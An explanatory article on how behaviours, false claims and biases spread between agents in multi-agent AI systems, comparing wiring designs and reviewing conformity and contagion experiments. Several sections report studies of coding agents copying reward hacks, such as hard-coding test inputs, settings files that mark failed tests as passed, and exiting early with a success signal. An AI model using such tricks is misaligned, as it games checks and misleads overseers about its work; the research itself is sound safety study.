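# How the wiring of multi-agent AI systems contains or accelerates the spread of behavior between agents

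## What spreads between agents, and the four ways of connecting them

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that work on a task together and read one another's messages, files or finished work. Companies use these systems to write software, look for security flaws and prove theorems. Agents that read each other's work can build on it and catch errors in it, but they can also pick up mistakes, biases and ways of cheating from it. A trait is any behavior, belief or preference that one agent shows and another can adopt. How far a trait spreads depends partly on how readily agents adopt it and partly on the system's wiring, meaning which agents receive output from which others.

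### How one agent's output reaches another

An agent is a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, running in a loop. The model reads its task, chooses an action such as running code or searching the web, reads the result and chooses again. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines the loop in terms of a history that starts with only the task. The surrounding software appends every action and its result to the history, and the model picks its next action from the history so far. The text that the model can take in at one time is its context. When the history outgrows the context, the software removes part of the history.

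Output from another agent enters in the same way, as more text in the history. Some systems paste the message straight in. Others leave it in a file or an inbox that the agent may not open, so a link between two agents does not guarantee that one sees the other's output. In one experiment in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), three agents worked beside a fourth that cheated, and 332 of the 420 agents in such teams read its message. Agents running on GPT models never read it, because they submitted their work as soon as their own tests passed.

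Links also differ in what they carry. The Decoder reports that Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, tried several kinds of reviewing agent, including one that received a worker's full transcript, one that received only the output and one that received only the codebase. The output can pass on at most a shortcut the worker took, while the transcript can also pass on the reasoning behind it.

Two agents can also behave alike without influencing each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that agents differ only in their context, their underlying model and the software around it, so agents that share all three tend to act the same. When 30 agents on the same model started building a game at the same moment, 18 of them created a code branch with an identical name. In a case like this, counting the agents that show a trait would badly overstate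 its spread. An agent should therefore count as adopting a trait only if it shows the trait after exposure and would not have done so otherwise. To measure adoption, an experimenter needs a comparison run or group without the exposure.

### Four things that studies call contagion

The mildest thing that spreads between agents is a false claim. An agent receives a wrong report, treats it as fact and builds on it or passes it along. It can do this without any change to its goals or habits. Anthropic tested how a listener agent handles false reports when choosing routes and doing other tasks. The listener received reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. As that rate increased, the routing accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while its Mythos 5 model stayed near 0.85.

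An agent can also give up its own answer for a neighbor's. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the experimenters prompted one member of a hiring panel to show a stereotypical bias for two rounds. The other members' judgments shifted too, and stayed shifted after the experimenters removed the prompt. This shift persisted within a single task, where earlier exchanges can still influence later ones.

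Copying a method goes further, since the agent has to apply what it has read to its own work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems that each included one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test. Some agents could read a teammate's submission that broke this rule. Those that then cheated wrote original code, so they had picked up the approach and not just the text.

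The most serious possibility is that agents pick up a disposition that lasts into a new task. Vaid tested for this by giving agents a second problem without showing them any teammates' work. Among agents that had seen a cheat labeled as accepted on the first problem, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. But both problems were in one conversation, so the accepted cheat was still in its history. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. In separate networks of 256 agents, cheating reached 30% on the first problem, yet all 3,055 agents that attempted the second followed the rule. No submission in those networks was labeled "accepted", so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the habit depended mostly on the context and weakened or vanished without it.

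A trait can outlast an agent's context if it is also stored elsewhere. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideologies that agents copied into their own memory files, where the ideas survived when the context was wiped. They counted an agent as infected only if its final memory file clearly advocated the ideology. Traits acquired through training are more durable still, because they are stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and clearing the context does not remove them. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a model trained on another model's output can acquire a tendency to hack its tasks, although the effect depends heavily on the setup.

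Most experiments measure whether agents adopt false claims, change their answers or copy methods, and they stop when the task ends. A high adoption rate is good evidence of how agents respond to text in their context, but much weaker evidence of how they will behave on the next task.

### Why a changed decision is not yet adoption

Suppose an agent screens 100 job applicants, then screens them again after reading a colleague's biased verdicts, and changes 20 of its own. If 18 of those changes move toward the colleague's view and two move away, the agent is mostly following the colleague. If ten move each way, the message has changed verdicts without shifting them in either direction overall. The rate of change is 20% in both cases, but net movement toward the bias is 16 percentage points in the first and zero in the second. Language models also vary from run to run, so some verdicts would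 have changed without the message.

This kind of instability does harm, above all to the applicants, but it does not create the new carriers that a trait needs to keep spreading. Counting only the decisions that changed cannot separate instability from spread, so *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) measures each separately.

### The communication graph

A communication graph shows which agents receive output from which others. Each agent is a point, and an arrow runs from the agent that sends output to the agent that receives it. Links can run one way or both ways. Chataigner and colleagues give the example of a hiring process in which a résumé screener sends its output to an HR assistant and a hiring manager. The assistant and the manager also write to each other, but neither writes to the screener. A bias that starts with the screener can therefore reach both of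 them, while a bias that starts with the manager can reach only the assistant.

An agent that shows the trait at the start is a seed. The agents linked to an agent are its neighbors, and their number is its degree. When links run one way, it matters which neighbors are counted, because an agent can adopt a trait only from agents whose output it reads and pass one only to agents that read its output. Timing also matters, since a trait can't spread across a link until the receiving agent acts again. In the hiring example the agents take turns, while in many group debates they all respond in every round.

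### Four architectures

In a **hub-and-spoke** system, one agent, the orchestrator, assigns work to other agents, which report back to it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, works this way, according to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026). The main agent writes code itself and sends subagents to search a large codebase or look into separate questions. Each subagent has its own context and returns condensed findings, so what one subagent learns can reach another only if the main agent passes it on.

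In a **chain**, or pipeline, each agent works on the previous agent's output. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a short chain. About 10,000 agents that could communicate with each other found a proof about the equations of fluid flow, and a different model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating it into a form that a computer can check.

In a **fully connected** system, every agent can receive output from every other. Researchers usually study it as a group debate, in which all agents answer, read all the answers and answer again. Anthropic's documentation describes a version in Claude Code called "agent teams", whose members share a task list and message each other directly. According to the same page, ordinary subagents can sometimes message each other too, so one product can move between architectures.

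A **hierarchical** system puts managers over teams, often in several layers. Cursor's system, which Fortune (2026) reported on in January, began without a hierarchy. Agents of equal status claimed tasks through a shared file. Lin recounts in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty of them slowed to the output of two or three. Cursor then introduced planners that create tasks, sub-planners for particular areas, and workers that each finish an assigned task without coordinating with other workers. Hundreds of agents arranged this way spent close to a week building a web browser.

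The table shows how much changes in a system of 13 agents when only the wiring differs. In the hierarchy, one top manager oversees three team leaders, each with three workers.

| Architecture | Links | Neighbors whose output an agent reads | Most steps from one agent to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub-and-spoke | 12, two-way | Hub 12, workers 1 | 2 |
| Chain | 12, one-way | 1 (the first agent has none) | 12 |
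| Fully connected | 78, two-way | 12 | 1 |
| Hierarchical | 12, two-way | Top manager 3, leaders 4, workers 1 | 4 |

Papers use these names less consistently than the table suggests. In *COOP²* (2026), a "chain" is a speaking order in which every agent broadcasts to all later ones, so the last of 13 agents would read messages from all twelve others instead of just one. The "centralized" system in *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026) consists of three specialists followed by a summarizer. Because the summarizer comes last, it cannot spread anything back to the specialists, whereas an orchestrator that works with its subagents over several rounds can.

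Shared files make the distinctions between these designs even less clear. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) notes that agents in a star-shaped system may still all see the full state of the work if they act in one shared environment. Cursor's workers, for example, do not coordinate with each other, but they all push code to the same branch.

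### Simple and complex contagion

The wiring determines how many neighbors can expose an agent to a trait, but whether that number matters depends on the trait. In simple contagion, one contact with the trait can be enough to pass it on, and each contact acts independently. A cold spreads this way. If each infected colleague has a one-in-two chance of passing it on, two colleagues give a 75% chance of infection and three give 87.5%.

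In complex contagion, an agent is unlikely to adopt a trait until several neighbors show it. For example, few people switch to a new messaging app because one friend has, but many switch once most of their friends use it. Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, used this choice in an experiment with language models. They define an agent's adoption threshold as the share of others that must adopt before it does.

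The difference can turn a ranking of architectures upside down. Take the 13 agents again, with one seed, placed first in the chain. Let the trait be simple, with a one-in-two chance of passing along each link and one attempt per link. In the chain it reaches the second agent half the time and the third a quarter of the time, and on average it gains about one adopter. In the fully connected group the seed converts about six agents at once, and those six then expose everyone who is left, so nearly the whole group adopts. (How likely transmission must be before a trait takes off in a large system has an exact answer for many graphs.)

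If agents adopt a complex trait only when at least half of the neighbors they read show it, the trait doesn't spread in the fully connected group, because the seed is only one of each agent's twelve neighbors. In the chain, each agent reads a single neighbor, so that neighbor alone meets the threshold. The complex trait therefore reaches every agent in the chain, even though the chain contained the simple trait.

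Cencetti, Contreras and colleagues (2023), in *Distinguishing simple and complex contagion processes on networks*, found a related effect in simulations on real contact networks, including one recorded in a workplace. Simple contagion reached the best-connected people early, but under a threshold rule they could adopt late, which makes sense because one adopter is a small share of their many contacts.

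Spread also depends heavily on whether agents respond to the share of their neighbors showing the trait or to the number. If an agent adopts the trait only when at least two neighbors show it, the chain blocks it, because no agent there reads more than one other. In the fully connected group, two seeds would convert the remaining eleven agents in a single round.

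## Traits that agents adopt only after several peers show them

The thresholds in those examples were assumptions. To test whether language models have them, experimenters tell a model how many of its peers accept a claim and record how likely the model is to accept it too. Plotting that probability against the number of peers gives an adoption curve. In simple contagion, as with the cold, the curve climbs fastest at the start and then flattens, because each further contact adds less than the one before. In complex contagion, the curve is S-shaped. The first few peers make little difference, the next few make a lot, and any more add little because the agent is already almost certain to adopt.

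In several experiments on language models, an agent's chance of accepting a claim followed an S-shaped curve as more peers stated it. The number of peers needed to persuade the agent ranged from two to nearly ten, depending on the claim, who the peers were and how the agent's instructions described them.

### Reading the curve from a model's scores

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, worked mainly with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024. They gave an agent a claim about the next day's weather, such as that it would be 22°C in Boston. They told it how many of its ten peers had accepted the claim and that the rest had not weighed in, then asked for a one-word answer, ADOPT or DECLINE. Weather forecasts suited the experiment because the model cannot look up the answer, the claims raise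 no moral question, and researchers can make a claim more or less plausible by changing the temperature.

The usual way to estimate a probability would be to ask many times and count the answers. Banerjee and Moghaddas read it from the model directly. Before a language model produces a word, it computes a score for every possible next piece of text. They took the score for the start of ADOPT, *a*, and the score for the start of DECLINE, *d*, and converted the difference into a probability:

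p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

Equal scores give a 50% probability of adoption, and a lead of 2 for ADOPT gives 88%. The probability was calculated for every number of endorsing peers from 0 to 10. The threshold is the number of endorsing peers at which the probability passes 50%, which can fall between two whole numbers.

The resulting curves were S-shaped, partly because the formula would produce an S even if each extra peer raised the score difference by the same amount. The position of the steep part is more informative, since it determines whether one peer is enough. On Mistral-7B, another small model, the threshold was 2.1 peers for a forecast of 22°C, 5.2 for 35°C and 9.9 for 45°C, so even a believable claim needed more than one endorsement on average.

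### What moves the threshold

The source of a claim mattered about as much as its content. When Banerjee and Moghaddas described the peers as professional meteorologists, Qwen accepted a plausible forecast after three of them endorsed it. When they described the peers as known rumor-spreaders, it took 9.4 endorsements. The agent's persona, the part of the prompt that describes its character, had the largest effect. Agents with a credulous persona adopted both plausible and implausible claims after one endorsement. Agents with a "hardened" or skeptical persona never adopted them, even when all ten peers had.

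Background information also changed the threshold. If the prompt mentioned a heat wave or a cold snap, the agent needed many more endorsements to accept a forecast of 22°C. Banerjee and Moghaddas conclude that plausibility, source and persona all affect the threshold through coherence, or how well a claim fits what the agent already accepts. Across 27 combinations of three factors, the sum of their separate effects accounted for 92% of the variation in Qwen's thresholds and 80% in Mistral's. One factor can therefore largely make up for another, as when an expert source offsets an unlikely forecast.

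These thresholds may not be properties of the model, because the standard persona used in most of the experiments included the sentence "If enough trusted peers accept a claim, you tend to accept it too". That is close to a description of complex contagion. The experiments show that a small model can follow such an instruction in a graded way, and that the details of the claim still matter when it does, but they can't show that the model would wait for several peers without the instruction.

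*When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) reports an S-shaped response to peer disagreement. In the experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash answered a yes-or-no question about green energy, mandatory vaccination or responsible AI. The prompt gave the model its supposed earlier answer and the percentage of its ten peers that had answered the opposite, then asked for a final answer. The model rarely changed its answer when few peers disagreed and nearly always did when almost all of them disagreed, with a sharp rise in between. On average, more than 70% of peers had to disagree before Gemini changed its answer in at least half of the trials. For OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the figure was 40 to 50%.

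The threshold also depended on the direction of the change. On questions about attitudes to green energy, Gemini switched from yes to no at 63% disagreement, but from no to yes only at 93%. On questions about values, it switched from yes to no at 85% and from no to yes at 63%. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compare this to human biases, such as the greater weight that people give to negative information. A simpler possible explanation is that the experimenters assigned the "previous" answer, so in some trials the peers were pushing the model toward the answer it would have given anyway, and in others away from it.

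### Newer models and checkable answers

All of these models are old by late-2026 standards. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in October. They asked each model 100 times to fill the blank in a sentence to see which words it tended to use. They then gave it multiple-choice questions with pairs of words as options, first with no peers and then after one, two, five or ten "participants" had all picked the word that the model chose less often.

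When the model produced both words on its own, a single participant raised the less favored word's share of answers by an average of 22 percentage points. Ten participants raised it by 49 points, and nearly all of that increase had appeared with five. For words the model had never produced, ten participants shifted the answers by 30 points if the word was close in meaning to the model's favorite, but had no effect if it was far in meaning.

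Averaged over many questions, one participant had almost half the effect of ten, which looks more like simple contagion than an S-curve. But the average can hide sharp thresholds on individual questions. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol chose a word for the view from a mountain, it always chose "breathtaking" over "spectacular" when it answered alone. It chose "spectacular" in 9% of trials with one participant and 99% with two. On a question about a new pupil's feelings, it chose "isolation" over "loneliness" in 41% of trials alone and 81% after one participant, so most of the shift came from the first exposure. The same model can therefore show either pattern, depending on the question.

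Peers have less influence on a model when it can check the answer, which it cannot do for a weather forecast or the best word for a sentence. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions in science, logic and simple perception, each with one correct answer. When seven peers all gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned their own answer for it in 13.3% of trials. The rate was 16.7% when the prompt placed the model and the peers in the same group, and 7.6% when it placed them in opposing groups. Even meaningless labels such as "Group Blue" and "Group Green" had this effect.

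Asking the models to reason before answering cut the rate with unlabeled peers from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the effect of the group labels. One-word tests like these may therefore underestimate the thresholds of agents that write software or check proofs, because such agents usually reason at length before they act.

In every result so far, the peers exist only as a number, a percentage or a list of answers, and none of them gives a reason. In a real team, an agent receives arguments, code and test results. One colleague's convincing explanation might change an agent's behavior when ten votes without reasons would not, and hearing the same bad explanation from ten colleagues might make the agent more suspicious. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert list the missing content as a limitation of their study. Until someone measures adoption curves with peers who give reasons, the thresholds are best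 read as showing how models respond to popularity alone.

### Number or share

The experiment by Rajasekaran and Vasileiou also suggests that agents respond to the number of peers and not just to their share. The participants always agreed with one another, so the share was 100% whether there was one participant or ten. The effect still more than doubled between one and five participants, and then stopped growing. A model that responded only to shares would have moved equally far each time.

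For larger groups the best evidence comes from experiments in which agents had nothing to go on except each other. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, built groups of up to 1,000 agents that each supported one of two opinions with meaningless names, such as "k" and "z". At every step one agent received a list of all the others and their opinions, and chose an opinion for itself. If *m* is the share of agents supporting k minus the share supporting z, the probability of choosing k closely followed

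P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

for nearly all models. This is another S-curve, centered on an even split. The number β, which they call the majority force, sets how steep it is. Suppose that 75% of the group supports k, so that *m* is 0.5. With β = 1 an agent picks k about 73% of the time, slightly less often than its share, and the majority gradually dissolves. With β = 2 it picks k 88% of the time, and the majority grows.

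Unanimity requires the force β to be even stronger. When all the others agree, an agent still dissents with a probability of roughly e^−2β, so a group of *N* agents has about *N*·e^−2β dissenters at any moment. That number falls below one only if β exceeds half the natural logarithm of *N*, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. But in most of the models that De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested, β shrank as the group grew. Above a certain group size, the agents could no longer agree on one opinion in a reasonable time. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000.

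In newer models, the majority force doesn't seem to weaken as groups grow, so size alone may not protect large groups from uniform adoption. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the measurement with Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500, and found that the force stayed level or rose slightly with size. The groups debated real topics, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels, so each model also had its own preference, which tended to weaken as the list of peers grew longer. Rewording the prompt shifted the curves somewhat but didn't change their shape.

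Together, the two kinds of experiment suggest that the number of peers matters for the first handful, and the share of peers matters after that. This inference draws on different tasks and models, and it doesn't establish how an agent's response depends on how many neighbors it has in an actual network. But it implies that a rule based only on shares, like the one under which a complex trait spread through the whole chain of 13 agents, overstates the influence of a single neighbor.

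### How one agent can show both kinds of contagion

Aiyappa, Flammini and Ahn (2024), in *Emergence of simple and complex contagion dynamics from weighted belief networks*, offer an explanation for why the same agent might adopt one belief after a single exposure but need several to adopt another. Their simulated agents are simple and don't use language models. Each agent has a network of concepts, and each link between two concepts is a belief with a strength between −1 (the concepts exclude each other) and +1 (they belong together).

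In their example, Bob is a tennis fan who thinks Roger Federer is good (+1), thinks match fixing is bad (−1), and believes Federer has nothing to do with match fixing (−1). Three linked beliefs are consistent if their product is positive, as it is here. If Bob accepted a rumor that Federer had fixed matches, the last belief would become +1 and the product would turn negative. To make his beliefs consistent again, Bob would have to reject the rumor or change another belief, perhaps his opinion of Federer.

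When an agent hears a neighbor state a belief, two forces act on its own version. One pulls it toward the neighbor's and the other pulls it toward consistency. With the weights that Aiyappa and colleagues used in their main simulations, and three beliefs per agent, the rule is

new strength = old strength + 1.5 × neighbor's strength + product of the agent's other two beliefs

with the result capped at −1 and +1. Take an agent with the inconsistent beliefs −1, +1 and +1, and let a neighbor state the first belief as +1. The new strength is −1 + 1.5 + 1 = 1.5, which the cap reduces to 1. One message has reversed the belief.

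Suppose an agent holds the consistent beliefs +1, +1 and +1, and a neighbor states the first as −1. The new strength is 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5, so the agent still holds the belief, but more weakly. A second such message brings the strength to 0 and a third to −0.5. If a neighbor who still holds the original belief states it between these messages, the belief returns to full strength. The agent reverses its belief only if contrary messages arrive often enough to outpace the supporting ones.

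In the simulations, adoption curves flattened from the start for agents with inconsistent beliefs, as in simple contagion, but were S-shaped for agents with consistent beliefs. On larger networks, beliefs that resolved an agent's inconsistency spread better through random links, while beliefs that had to displace another consistent set spread better through clustered links.

The results with language models fit this picture, although none of them tests it directly. Background facts that contradicted a forecast raised its threshold, and current models did not move toward words far from their own choice. The formula for the scores leads to a similar conclusion. An agent that already accepts a claim almost half the time on its own starts near the middle of the S-curve, where the slope is steepest, so the first peers have the most effect, as in the curve for a cold. GPT-6 Sol, for example, chose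 "isolation" 41% of the time with no peers. The same logic may help explain why coding agents copy a cheat after one exposure, since a test that no correct solution can pass leaves them with a conflict that the cheat resolves.

### Clustered wiring

Clustering is the degree to which an agent's neighbors are also neighbors of one another. It matters for complex contagion because it makes the same agent more likely to see several adopters. In a ring, for example, each agent might read the three agents on either side. If three adjacent agents accept a claim, the next agent along reads all three, so half of its six neighbors accept it. If the links were random, mostly different agents would read each of the three believers, and most of those readers would see only one believer among their six neighbors.

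Banerjee and Moghaddas tested this with 30 agents that had an average of six neighbors each. They started each run with 12% of the agents as seeds and used a borderline claim, a forecast of 36°C. At each step, the software calculated the share of an undecided agent's neighbors that believed the claim and put it in the agent's prompt as a number out of ten. Over 100 runs of each design, an average of 67% of agents ended up believing the claim on the clustered ring, compared with 43% on the random network. The gap was smaller with Mistral (83% against 65%) and with claims about commuting times (62% against 48%).

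The advantage appears only in a narrow range of conditions. Banerjee and Moghaddas tested for it with claims that were neither too plausible nor too implausible, because outside that range most runs end the same way on any network. Averages can also be misleading near the tipping point. In a separate test on networks where a few agents had many links, identical starting conditions led to near-total adoption in some runs and very little in others.

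The result applies most directly to designs that combine tightly connected teams with a few links between teams. None of the four architectures is a ring, and three of them (hub-and-spoke, chain and strict hierarchy) have no clustering because no agent's neighbors are linked to each other. A fully connected group has the most clustering possible, but each agent also reads every other agent, which dilutes the influence of a few seeds.

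Whether a dense group reaches agreement can depend on which answer starts in the minority. In experiments with 100 agents, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert placed Gemini agents on ten networks, gave 20% of them the minority answer and asked the agents whether their feeling toward green energy was positive because of its financial benefits. When the minority answer was yes, all ten networks became unanimous within about five rounds. When it was no, the fully connected network never became unanimous in ten runs, while a lattice, in which agents read only nearby agents, always did.

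The thresholds for this question explain most of this. Agents switched from yes to no at 55% disagreement but from no to yes only at 95%. In the fully connected network, each of the 20 agents answering no reads 99 others, of which 80 answer yes. That 81% disagreement is too little to make them switch, and the agents answering yes see only 20% disagreement, so no agent switches. With the answers swapped, 81% is more than enough to turn a yes into a no. On the lattice, some agents answering no happen to have neighbors that almost all answer yes. They switch, which leaves the remaining ones more isolated. Clustering alone did not determine the outcome. Like the fully connected network, the most clustered of the other nine networks never became unanimous when the minority answered no, but the lattice, which is also fairly clustered, always did.

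### Consensus that outlasts the pressure behind it

Once most of an agent's neighbors show a complex trait, they can keep one another from dropping it. To measure this, Banerjee and Moghaddas needed a second curve, for the probability that an agent keeps a belief it already has. They told the agent that it believed the claim, reported how many of its ten peers still did, and asked it to answer MAINTAIN or ABANDON. They then added committed agents, which always show the trait. They raised these agents' share of the group in steps from zero to 40% and then lowered it back to zero, while ordinary agents could adopt or abandon the claim.

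The claim caught on only under considerable pressure, but the group then stayed at full adoption even after the last committed agent had gone. The gap between the upward and downward paths was almost four times as large for a forecast of 45°C as for one of 22°C. An unlikely claim is hard to establish, but an agent whose ten peers all believe it almost never gives it up. The setup favors this outcome because the prompt restates the agent's own belief and no agent ever checks the actual temperature.

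The effect also appeared in 2026 experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, where agents saw only the others' opinions and were not reminded of their own earlier ones. On a question about gender identity, 35 committed agents pushed a group of 50 to the opposite of the opinion it normally settled on, and the group kept that opinion after the committed agents left. On renewable energy, the group went back to preferring renewables after the committed agents left, even when there had been 225 of them.

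Whether a consensus against the model's own preference lasts depends on how strong the majority's pull is relative to that preference. De Marzo and colleagues add the preference to the S-curve as a shift, *h*, so that the probability becomes ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]. An agent is then undecided when slightly less than half of the group supports its preferred option. An unwanted consensus can last only if β is above 1 and *h* is small. With β = 2, the limit for *h* is about 0.27, at which agents are undecided when 37% of the group supports their preferred option. If they are already undecided at 30%, the unwanted consensus collapses without outside intervention. The conditions for a lasting unwanted consensus were met on more than 60% of the 100 topics for Gemma 3 27B and about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

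## Traits that agents adopt after a single exposure

Cheating on a programming task can spread between agents far more easily than a doubtful weather forecast. In experiments by Vaid, most agents on three OpenAI models cheated after seeing one teammate do it, even though their instructions forbade it. Seeing more examples of cheating had little further effect. Other experiments suggest that a single message or plan can also be enough to spread a behavior. The result depends heavily on the model and on what accompanies the example.

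### One accepted cheat

Vaid ran 17 experiments and wrote down the design and predictions of each before it started. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for every round it worked. About 80% of these ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent received one of the programming problems with a faulty test and could take up to 20 actions to read files, write code and run tests. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or write ABORT and explain the fault. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass, for example with code that checked for the test's input and returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

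Agents in teams could also open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The software marked each entry "accepted" if it passed every visible test and "rejected" otherwise, so it accepted cheats and rejected correct solutions.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In the first round of teamwork, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given it.

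Vaid then planted up to three accepted cheats in the record and measured how many agents cheated:

| Model | No cheat in view | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

These curves rise steeply and then flatten, but a plain S-curve also flattens near the top, even though every extra exposure adds the same amount to the underlying score difference, such as the one between ADOPT and DECLINE. Converting the percentages back into score differences shows that the first cheat added 4.1 for GPT-4.1, while the next two added about 0.5 each. For Terra, the first added 1.9 and the next two about 0.2 each. These figures are rough, with 78 agents per point, but the first cheat clearly counted for several times as much as any later one.

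In simple contagion, each cheat would also influence agents independently of the others, but that did not happen here. One cheat converted about half of the Terra agents that would otherwise have stayed honest. If each additional cheat had converted half of the rest, three would have raised the cheating rate to about 89%, but the actual rate was 68%. Some Terra runs seem to stay honest no matter how many cheats are in view.

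Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, never cheated. In all 84 runs with an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test.

Most of these cheats were planted, but Vaid also ran some teams without planting any. In those teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work.

### Labels, reviewers and warnings

Vaid next kept the cheat the same and changed what the agents read about it. The odds of copying were about 22 times higher when the cheat was labeled "accepted" than when the label was "rejected", missing or reversed. Adding one line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate cut copying from 96% to 68%.

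Rejecting cheats gave only limited protection against their spread. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, where other agents could read it. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat there, 59 also cheated.

A warning worked better if it came before the cheat was labeled "accepted". When the cheat had no label, a chat message from an honest teammate naming the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In a separate test with one cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. When the cheat had an "accepted" label, 82% of agents cheated after a warning, compared with 20% after the same warning when it had no label.

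Where the message appeared also mattered. A note that an honest agent left above its code in the record barely reduced cheating (78 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 without it). A chat message in which the cheater recommended its own method had no effect, perhaps because the agents had already seen the code.

### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test whether cheating would spread further. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted correct code. When the 64 honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent began cheating to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%.

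The planted cheater can't account for most of the early cases. Each network had 191 agents that Vaid had not planted, and the early cases were 11% of those, or about 21, but the cheater had only about six neighbors. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none of those with an empty record did. Some agents probably cheated because they could see that correct code failed.

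Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents with none. This gap probably overstates the effect of having a cheating neighbor, because the experiment did not assign cheating neighbors at random. Agents in the same network shared a problem, and some problems may lead to more cheating than others. The experiments with planted records are better evidence of cause and effect.

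In Vaid's study, cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in clustered ones. Banerjee and Moghaddas found the reverse for weather claims. Cheating would be expected to spread further through random links if agents adopt it after a single exposure, because the repeated exposure that clustered links provide then adds nothing. But Vaid's study had little power to detect such a difference, so it could be due to chance.

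The evidence that the habit can last comes from agents that worked on two problems in one conversation. The networks provide little evidence about this, because each agent in them worked on only one problem and so appears to have had no earlier cheating to repeat. No agent in the networks cheated on the second problem, which shows that a planted cheater can fail to start an outbreak, depending on the problem.

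### Cheats that pass from small models to large ones

Vaid's agents learned to cheat during the task, whereas Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied cheats that a model had already learned in training. Their paper is *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, and reward hacking means earning a good score from an automated check without doing the task. They trained small open-weight models on about 47,000 synthetic documents that described ways to fool test software and condemned those methods. They then rewarded the models for passing tests.

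The models learned to use the tricks anyway. One based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly added a settings file that made failed tests appear as passed. Another based on Gemma-3-12B mostly ended the test program early with a success signal.

Fourteen other models then read three, five or ten of these agents' passing submissions before writing their own code. The submissions all solved different problems, so the models had no answer to copy. A result counted as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the normal tests and failed a stricter check that the trick could not fool. The table shows how often five of the models hacked after reading submissions from the Qwen-based agent. The last column extrapolates from the rate with three submissions, assuming that each further submission had the same independent chance of converting the model.

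| Model | 3 read | 5 read | 10 read | 10 read, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 73% | 77% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52% | 74% | 85% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15% | 16% | 17% | 42% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 25% | 41% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | 3% |

Opus 4.7's behavior is fairly close to simple contagion. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 5, three submissions produced most of the effect, much as in Vaid's curves. Only Qwen3-235B showed an effect that rose faster than it would if exposures acted independently, which is a sign of reinforcement.

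The kind of trick also mattered. Opus 4.7 hacked 18% of the time, instead of 52%, when it saw three submissions in which the Gemma-based agent ended the tests early. Hu and colleagues suggest that a settings file looks like part of an ordinary test setup, while a command that ends the program has no obvious connection to the problem.

The ranking of developers is the opposite of Vaid's, where the OpenAI models copied and the Claude model did not. The two studies used different models and different tricks. Vaid's instructions also explicitly forbade the cheat, while the instructions from Hu and colleagues did not mention cheating.

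GPT-5.5 became less resistant after a failed attempt, which a test limited to first attempts would not have shown. In another experiment, agents whose first attempt failed saw the test output and could try again. On these retries, GPT-5.5 hacked in about 15% of cases when it could see three of the Qwen-based agent's submissions, and in 25% when it could see ten.

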